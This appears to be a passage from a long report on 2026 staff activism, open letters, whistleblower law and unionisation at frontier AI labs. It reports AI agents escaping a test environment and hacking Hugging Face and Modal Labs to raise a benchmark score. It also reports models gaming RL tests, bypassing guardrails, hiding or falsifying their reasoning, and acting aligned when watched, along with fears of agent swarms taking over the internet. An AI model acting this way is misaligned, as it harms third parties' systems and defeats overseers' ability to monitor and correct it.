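Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it for alignment research. PBS News highlighted this passage in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

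Despite the timing, Coxon may not have prompted the essay, because the other evidence suggests that it was already under way. Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but agreeing afterward does not mean that Coxon persuaded him.

Amodei said he changed his mind "over the last few months" because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Both developments came before the resignation. He took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that AI company employees had published in July. Fortune noted on September 10 that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted.

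The essay would also have been difficult to produce in four days. It committed Anthropic to giving outsiders employee-like access, which the company's security staff and lawyers would presumably have had to consider. Paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives. A company in a hurry could perhaps have managed it, but several weeks of preparation is more likely.

Amodei's plan also differed from what Coxon wanted. Coxon had suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. If the resignation had forced Amodei to write, one might expect him to have conceded more to Coxon's central proposal.

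Coxon may still have affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it. After his posts, a chief executive warning about the dangers of AI had a huge audience and employees who needed an answer. A draft dated August would show that Amodei had reached his position independently, but Anthropic has not published one. On the available evidence, Anthropic would probably have made the same proposal that autumn if Coxon had stayed.

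### What changed in training and release

Anthropic changed some of its practices over the next three months. In November, Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work. Zarkesh credits the company with delaying its next frontier pre-training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These are significant sacrifices for a company racing its competitors. But they were part of Amodei's program, so Coxon is responsible for them only to the extent that he influenced it.

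Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this wait absurdly short. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks. The promise covers only that kind of research, so Anthropic could still sell the model in the meantime.

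No company is known to have canceled or delayed a release because of Coxon. OpenAI paused later that month and decided to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so because of a containment failure and poor test results. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warning and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to paddo, Sanders was already drafting the bill when Coxon resigned.

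## Have open letters and internal pressure changed frontier labs in 2026?

Jacob Coxon resigned at the end of a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies' computers. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic and Meta later reported similar break-ins by their own models.

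### What the signatories wanted

On July 28, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted only the option to pause later.

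They turned to the government because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Two labs may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, since it either takes the lead or avoids falling behind, so both race. A promise to slow down is not enough unless each lab can check that the other is keeping it and somebody can penalize a lab that breaks it. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, pointed out that an agreement between labs to slow down may also break competition law.

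The cautious wording let people who disagreed with each other sign. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as "viemccoy" signed despite opposing any stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security lapses to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. However, the wording also means a lab could keep training at full speed without refusing anything its employees asked for.

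### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, which leaves 18 from other companies. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

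Mowshowitz also quoted estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided slightly later signature counts by staff numbers from LinkedIn. Trask estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because Google's signatories included people in other divisions, such as Google Cloud.

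Many signatories were rank-and-file technical staff, including Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who both resigned that autumn, and Joe Carlsmith, a main author of Claude's constitution. Recruiters, salespeople and executives also signed. The executives included Amodei, four of his Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, almost eight weeks before the letter.

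The letter is therefore hard to treat as pressure from employees on executives. A chief executive signed it alongside his staff, and neither had to give up anything, whereas the employees who protested against Project Maven wanted their chief executive to give up a contract. Employees may have persuaded some executives in private, but nobody has published evidence of this. The letter probably had more effect on the employees. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. An engineer who had worried privately could now see that hundreds of colleagues and several bosses shared the worry, which may have made it easier for Anthropic researchers to back Coxon publicly six weeks later.

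### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. Neither endorsement included a commitment to train or release models differently.

The labs' public support for slowing down became much stronger on September 12, when Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei borrowed the letter's phrase but gave other reasons, including the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

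State lawmakers had already taken up the idea. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated September 3, the sponsors of three state laws asked the labs to set up a pacing framework they could all agree on and verify.

The federal response was mixed. That month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and OpenAI signed an accord with the president. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged companies across the industry to admit embedded evaluators. These were the government actions closest to what the signatories had requested, though a hotline does not limit how fast anyone trains a model. Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "HOAX" that would weaken the United States against China, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company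 Leaders* (Wright, 2026).

The administration had restricted AI models before the letter appeared. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials had also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. Those decisions affected who could use finished models, whereas the letter is not known to have had a comparable effect.

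### OpenAI's money and its position on state bills

Researchers at OpenAI say they have had more success with the company's politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, had planned to donate another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, although some of the company's researchers had publicly criticized the group. Curi reported that he had dropped the plan by the end of September. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from opposing regulation and candidates who supported it.

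OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company had a lot of internal debate but that what "ultimately drives" its positions is what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. Curi added that executives had adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny, and that they were trying to shape regulation in their favor because they thought some was inevitable.

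The backlash could explain why OpenAI became friendlier to regulation. It explains Brockman's decision less well, because a company that expects new laws still has reason to fund politicians who favor lenient ones. Researchers had objected to the group itself, so it is more plausible that they influenced his decision. However, Altman had just endorsed slower development, so another large gift to the group would also have invited accusations of hypocrisy.

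For the state bills, staff influence is harder to separate from other causes. Anthropic had already supported a transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, so OpenAI may have been catching up with a competitor. OpenAI's support for the California bill came too late to change its text much.

A source close to the Trump administration attributed more influence to the researchers than OpenAI did, complaining to Curi that they had "neutered" the company in policy debates. The source had no reason to flatter the researchers but may have wanted to make OpenAI look weak. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. An OpenAI investor also thought researchers had leverage, and told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people.

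### Amodei's proposal for federal legislation

On November 30, Amodei published five principles for a federal law on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
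2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.
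5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit and the industry-wide pacing rule come closest to what the signatories had asked for, since both are ways to pace automated AI research. Embedded evaluators would help enforce them. In September Amodei had called such evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. The first principle also resembles a request by Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, for labs to be more open about frontier training and internal deployment.

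The proposal for mandatory testing cannot have come from the letter, because Amodei had already made it in a June essay. In the essay, he compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests under the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the essay seven weeks before the letter.

The November principles omit the international effort the signatories wanted, although Amodei had made global coordination the last step of his September plan. He paired the proposed law with tighter export controls to stop China from catching up. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which ruled out the ban some employees might have supported.

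Anthropic's lobbying had lagged behind its chief executive's essays. On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might even make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into policy language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the reply and found it inadequate.

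Anthropic then promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The backlash from AI safety advocates may explain the stronger November proposal better than the July letter does, since Anthropic circulated the weaker bill even though Amodei had signed that letter.

### Regulatory capture and the White House

VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to regulate for the industry's benefit. Large labs can afford audits and waiting periods more easily than start-ups can, and a limit on everyone's speed would help whichever company is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a similar concern in September, when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to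 sell shares to the public. Amodei himself had written that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The charge is less convincing against the other parts of the plan. Evaluators with the kind of access employees have could embarrass Anthropic, and a government with blocking power could stop its most profitable model. Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. Sacks's suspicion fits the leaked October draft better.

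The White House is hostile to any such law. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

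### What employees fear about unreleased models

Executives and employees publicly agreed on the need for pacing, but many employees thought their companies were still moving too fast. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

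The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but some of the most advanced internal models now omit that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Wright quoted a September warning by Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, that models increasingly detect when someone is watching them and will therefore seem aligned when they are not. If so, a release gate becomes less reliable as models improve, because reviewers can act only on faults their tests reveal.

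One option under discussion was for companies to keep their strongest models internal. That would protect the public from misuse, but a lab could still use the model to build its successor, the danger the July signatories had described. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that they would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow more security work. Wright pointed out that both companies nevertheless continued to train increasingly powerful models.

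The number of employees who hold these views is unknown. Mills's sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies, which together employ about 16,000 people by Trask's figures. But the report is good evidence that a group of employees wanted more than executives had offered, and those who wanted training to stop had not succeeded.

### How many of the changes reached a system

Employees and commentators have linked many of the changes at frontier labs in 2026 to staff pressure. Some affected only what the companies said. Others affected their lobbying, their internal procedures, or the AI systems themselves (how a model behaves, whether and when it is released, and who can use it).

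| Change | Kind | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter | Words | Leaders already favored preparing to pace |
| Four labs endorsed a slower pace in September | Words | Agent break-ins, faster AI progress |
| Brockman dropped a $25 million donation | Lobbying | Political backlash, Altman's support for slowing down |
| OpenAI backed bills in Illinois and California | Lobbying | Political backlash, Anthropic's earlier support in Illinois |
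| Amodei proposed a federal law | Lobbying | His June proposals, criticism of the leaked bill |
| Anthropic admitted evaluators and adopted a 14-day wait | Procedure | Amodei's own plan |
| OpenAI tightened its release gates | Procedure | Agent break-ins, September containment failure |
| OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra | Systems | Training already paused, public pressure |
| Anthropic delayed its next training run | Systems | Protection of valuable model weights |

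Only two of the nine changes affected an AI system, and there is no evidence that the letter caused either. OpenAI's researchers helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra by finding faults in it during testing, which was part of their job. OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack, but it did so in response to the attack and had never planned to release that model.

The cause of Anthropic's delay is less clear. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of training from November to January to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the change. Pressure from employees may have contributed, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing the theft of its weights. The delay will affect users only if the two extra months make the next model safer.

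## What rights do staff have to warn, refuse or bargain?

The employees who told reporters in November 2026 that they feared their companies' unreleased models spoke anonymously. The law gives AI staff a limited right to warn others of danger and almost no right to refuse an assignment. They can bargain collectively, but their employers mostly don't have to discuss what they build or whom they sell it to.

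### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many it was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

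Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had promised not to disparage them in return.

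The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because few people would risk that much money to find out whether the company meant it. The agreements' effect was also hidden, since nobody who had signed could explain their silence.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind or still did. Six signed anonymously, including everyone who was still at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

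- not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

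The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. Details of a dangerous capability may also help a competitor or an attacker. No frontier lab is known to have agreed to this request.

The other requests had more success. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. Neither change gave staff a right they could enforce in court, so the signatories' main point about the law still held.

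### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports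 a concern.

A product engineer who learns of the same danger has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of law-breaking. Contractors may have no protection under either law, and neither law does much to protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

The European Union's rules cover more people. Since August 2, 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and former employees. A whistleblower may report inside the company or to the authorities. The whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

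However, the report must concern a breach of the act, which exempts most research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as AI used exclusively for military purposes. Those exemptions cover much of what worried staff in 2026. A researcher in San Francisco who reported a breach to Brussels would probably also struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

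The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has not become law. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. This last category would address the "Right to Warn" signatories' main complaint, because it applies even if the company has broken no law. Someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to make staff waive these rights. The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the press.

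None of these measures would protect an engineer who objects only that a lawful contract is immoral. They probably would not cover Zoë Hitzig's complaint about advertising in ChatGPT either.

### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, had signed a contract that barred her from criticizing the company for life. She criticized it anyway in a BBC interview. Breese writes that Liguori had always been prepared for Google to fire her but saw the risk of a lawsuit as different. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some of them compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

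The Washington Post reported the dispute on November 3. Google said that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had removed it from new hires' contracts. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) explains that staff wanted it out of existing contracts too, because executives' assurances left them unsure what they could safely say. An executive can withdraw an assurance more easily than a company can change a signed contract. One employee told the Post that if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

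Google could not have enforced the whole clause. British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and must meet stricter conditions to tell a newspaper than to tell a manager or regulator. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that the law does not protect all public criticism. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon might qualify, but Liguori's opinion that Google should not supply armies probably would not, so the clause mattered most for moral objections.

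Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported from interviews with Liguori and two current employees that by December 1 Google was also looking to amend the old contracts. Liguori very probably caused these changes, since she made the clause public and Google conceded within weeks, though no court or regulator had intervened. But the concession concerns what people may say after they leave, and it has not altered any AI system or military contract.

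### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Companies seldom admit to dismissing someone for raising a concern, so these cases usually become disputes about motive. Google's most famous case began in late 2020, when Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team. They and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant research and that the team had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline.

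Gebru asked Google who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and told the company that if it didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticizing Google's record on diversity. On December 2 Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and called the email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru maintains that she never resigned and that Google fired her.

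Mitchell publicly defended Gebru. According to Axios, she also used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) quotes the company's explanation that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several outside accounts. Google dismissed Mitchell in February for breaking its conduct and security rules.

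Google's stated reasons may be accurate but incomplete. Any large company would object to an employee sending thousands of files outside the company, but Mitchell was collecting them because of a dispute that began with research on Google's own technology. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Google later changed its procedures for reviewing research and handling senior departures. The paper came out in March 2021 and was widely read, so Google did not suppress its findings. But Google lost the two people best placed to press those findings on its product teams, and it kept developing large language models.

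### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable by humans. Wang helped lead work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter popularized.

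OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust on which its work depends. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations, but did not disclose them.

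In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 8 letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny misconduct. They write that they did not leak to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor, and that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, a task that was part of his job. The letter argues that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. It also says that Balesni had the support of senior people, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

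Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had read an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. She writes that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without OpenAI's evidence. The company has good reason to protect security research and private email, and it may be unable to discuss personnel matters freely. The three want to clear their names. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, its failure to explain the violations has consequences. Korbak and colleagues report that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal in September. An employee who does not know which conversation with an outsider led to a dismissal will probably avoid all such conversations, including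 useful ones. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. The rules for OpenAI's embedded assessors, which emerged in November, are clearer but restrict the assessors' contact with employees.

SB 53 would probably not help the three even if their account is accurate. The act covers their kind of job, but it protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, not conversations with METR or rival labs. California employers can also generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the employee has to show that the real reason was illegal.

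### Is there a right to refuse?

No general law in Britain or the United States lets an engineer refuse a lawful assignment on ethical grounds and keep the job. Religious objectors have somewhat more protection. American employers must try to accommodate religious beliefs, including moral convictions held as strongly as a religion, unless doing so would substantially burden the business. British law forbids discrimination over serious philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism, but an employer may still be able to justify requiring the work. An engineer who builds some military software but objects to one contract would find it hard to rely on either law.

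A 1981 American case shows how limited legal help can be. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana steel foundry until his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He asked to be laid off, the company refused, and he quit. The Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, but the ruling gave him no right to stay with the company and do other work.

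Some companies let staff who object to a project move to another, as Microsoft offered to do during the protest over its Army headset. Managers can withdraw such an offer or make it awkward to accept. Staff at Google DeepMind are trying to get this right in writing through a union.

### The DeepMind union drive

Interest in a union grew after Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons in February 2025. According to organizers writing in ZNetwork's *AI workers against the war machine*, Google did this without any input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team. In spring 2026, while Google was agreeing to supply the Pentagon with Gemini for classified work, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition.

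Only CWU members took part in the vote at DeepMind, though some news outlets reported that the company's researchers had voted to unionize. Reports of the vote do not give the number of members. Google said in May that no formal unionization vote had taken place, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*.

The organizers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore its promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools, Computer Weekly reports. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Other demands are more typical of unions, such as assurances about layoffs caused by automation.

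A British union can win recognition, meaning the right to negotiate on behalf of a group of workers, even if the employer objects:

1. The union asks the employer for voluntary recognition. The employer has 10 working days to answer and can propose talks, which open a further window of 20 working days.
2. If talks fail, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body. The committee checks whether the union has enough support, which traditionally includes membership of at least 10 percent of the group it wants to represent.
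3. The two sides try to agree on the "bargaining unit", the jobs that the union would represent. If they can't, the committee decides.
4. The committee can grant recognition without a vote if most of the unit already belongs to the union. Otherwise it normally orders a ballot.

The union wins the ballot if more people vote for it than against. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed a further requirement that at least 40 percent of the whole unit vote yes, which had let employers benefit from low turnout. Since October 30, 2026, unions have also had a legal right to recruit in workplaces, and employers that keep refusing them entry can face fines of up to £500,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to admit a different union, Prospect, which hopes to represent Google's British staff more widely.

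Google rejected the request for recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks failed, and John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left them to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On November 12 the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. Google said it had acted in good faith throughout and listened to employees on both sides, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

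Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May the CWU said more than 1,000 workers at DeepMind's London offices. Bot Mutiny, summarizing a WIRED article, gives about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 in the London office. The difference matters because researchers outside product teams might vote differently from the engineers who build Gemini. The figures may remain uncertain until the two sides or the committee settle the bargaining unit, which can take a separate hearing. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes one on October 29 for British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, with a decision due by November 20.

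Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that DeepMind's employees would vote soon. This was what the organizers expected, but no ballot date had been reported by early December, and the committee was not known to have ruled on the application.

### What employers must bargain over

Even if DeepMind staff won union recognition, Google would not have to negotiate with them about the Pentagon. When a British union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The committee can impose a procedure for the talks but cannot make the employer agree to anything. Google used the same terms in May, when it told AFP it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). DeepMind's management now argues that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts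 or technologies they work on, according to Steinhorn. The company is probably right about what the law requires, but it is free to discuss more.

The law supports some of the union's demands more than others. Employers must consult a recognized union before making 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days, and this duty would help with the demand about automation. Google need not bargain over a right to refuse projects, because the law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays.

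That right could still matter if staff went on strike. British law protects unions from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms, working conditions or the allocation of work. A court might treat a strike to end Google's business with an army as political, but a strike over whether DeepMind can discipline an engineer for declining a weapons project looks more like a dispute about employment terms.

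American law has a broader list. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer must bargain with a recognized union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The courts let employers choose whether to bargain over decisions about the basic direction of a business, which almost certainly include its choice of products and customers. Rules on assigning work and disciplining people who refuse it fit more naturally under terms and conditions of employment, so a union could probably make an American lab negotiate over a right to refuse work, but not over the contract that prompted the demand.

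American researchers would need a recognized union before they could bargain, and none is known to represent them at a frontier lab. The Alphabet Workers Union accepts Google engineers as members but has no general right to bargain for them. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7 percent of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, which could rule out many senior researchers who lead teams.

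Employees without a union have some protection when they act together over their working conditions. A petition about pay or unsafe offices clearly qualifies, but one that concerns only how a customer uses the product may not, unless the staff can connect it to their own jobs. The people Google dismissed over Project Nimbus faced the same difficulty. Staff are therefore on safer legal ground when they object to being assigned military work without warning than when they object to the war itself.

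## Under what conditions do staff values carry weight?

The law leaves most decisions about products and customers to employers, so staff who want to change one usually need leverage. Belfield uses a definition from labor economics, in which a side has bargaining power if it can impose losses on the other for failing to agree and can avoid or absorb its own. An engineer who resigns over a contract leaves the company to find a replacement, but also gives up a salary and perhaps some unvested shares.

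Several researchers have tried to explain when technology workers win such contests. Belfield looked at activism by AI researchers between 2013 and 2019. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys the people who can influence how companies govern AI, including managers, workers, investors and journalists. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) examines how protests over social issues lead to organizing over pay and conditions. This work and the cases since 2018 suggest seven conditions that might help staff: scarce skills, a shared culture, information about what the company is building, outside allies, divided leadership, a company with little to lose by giving in, and formal rights.

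### Scarce skills and a shared culture

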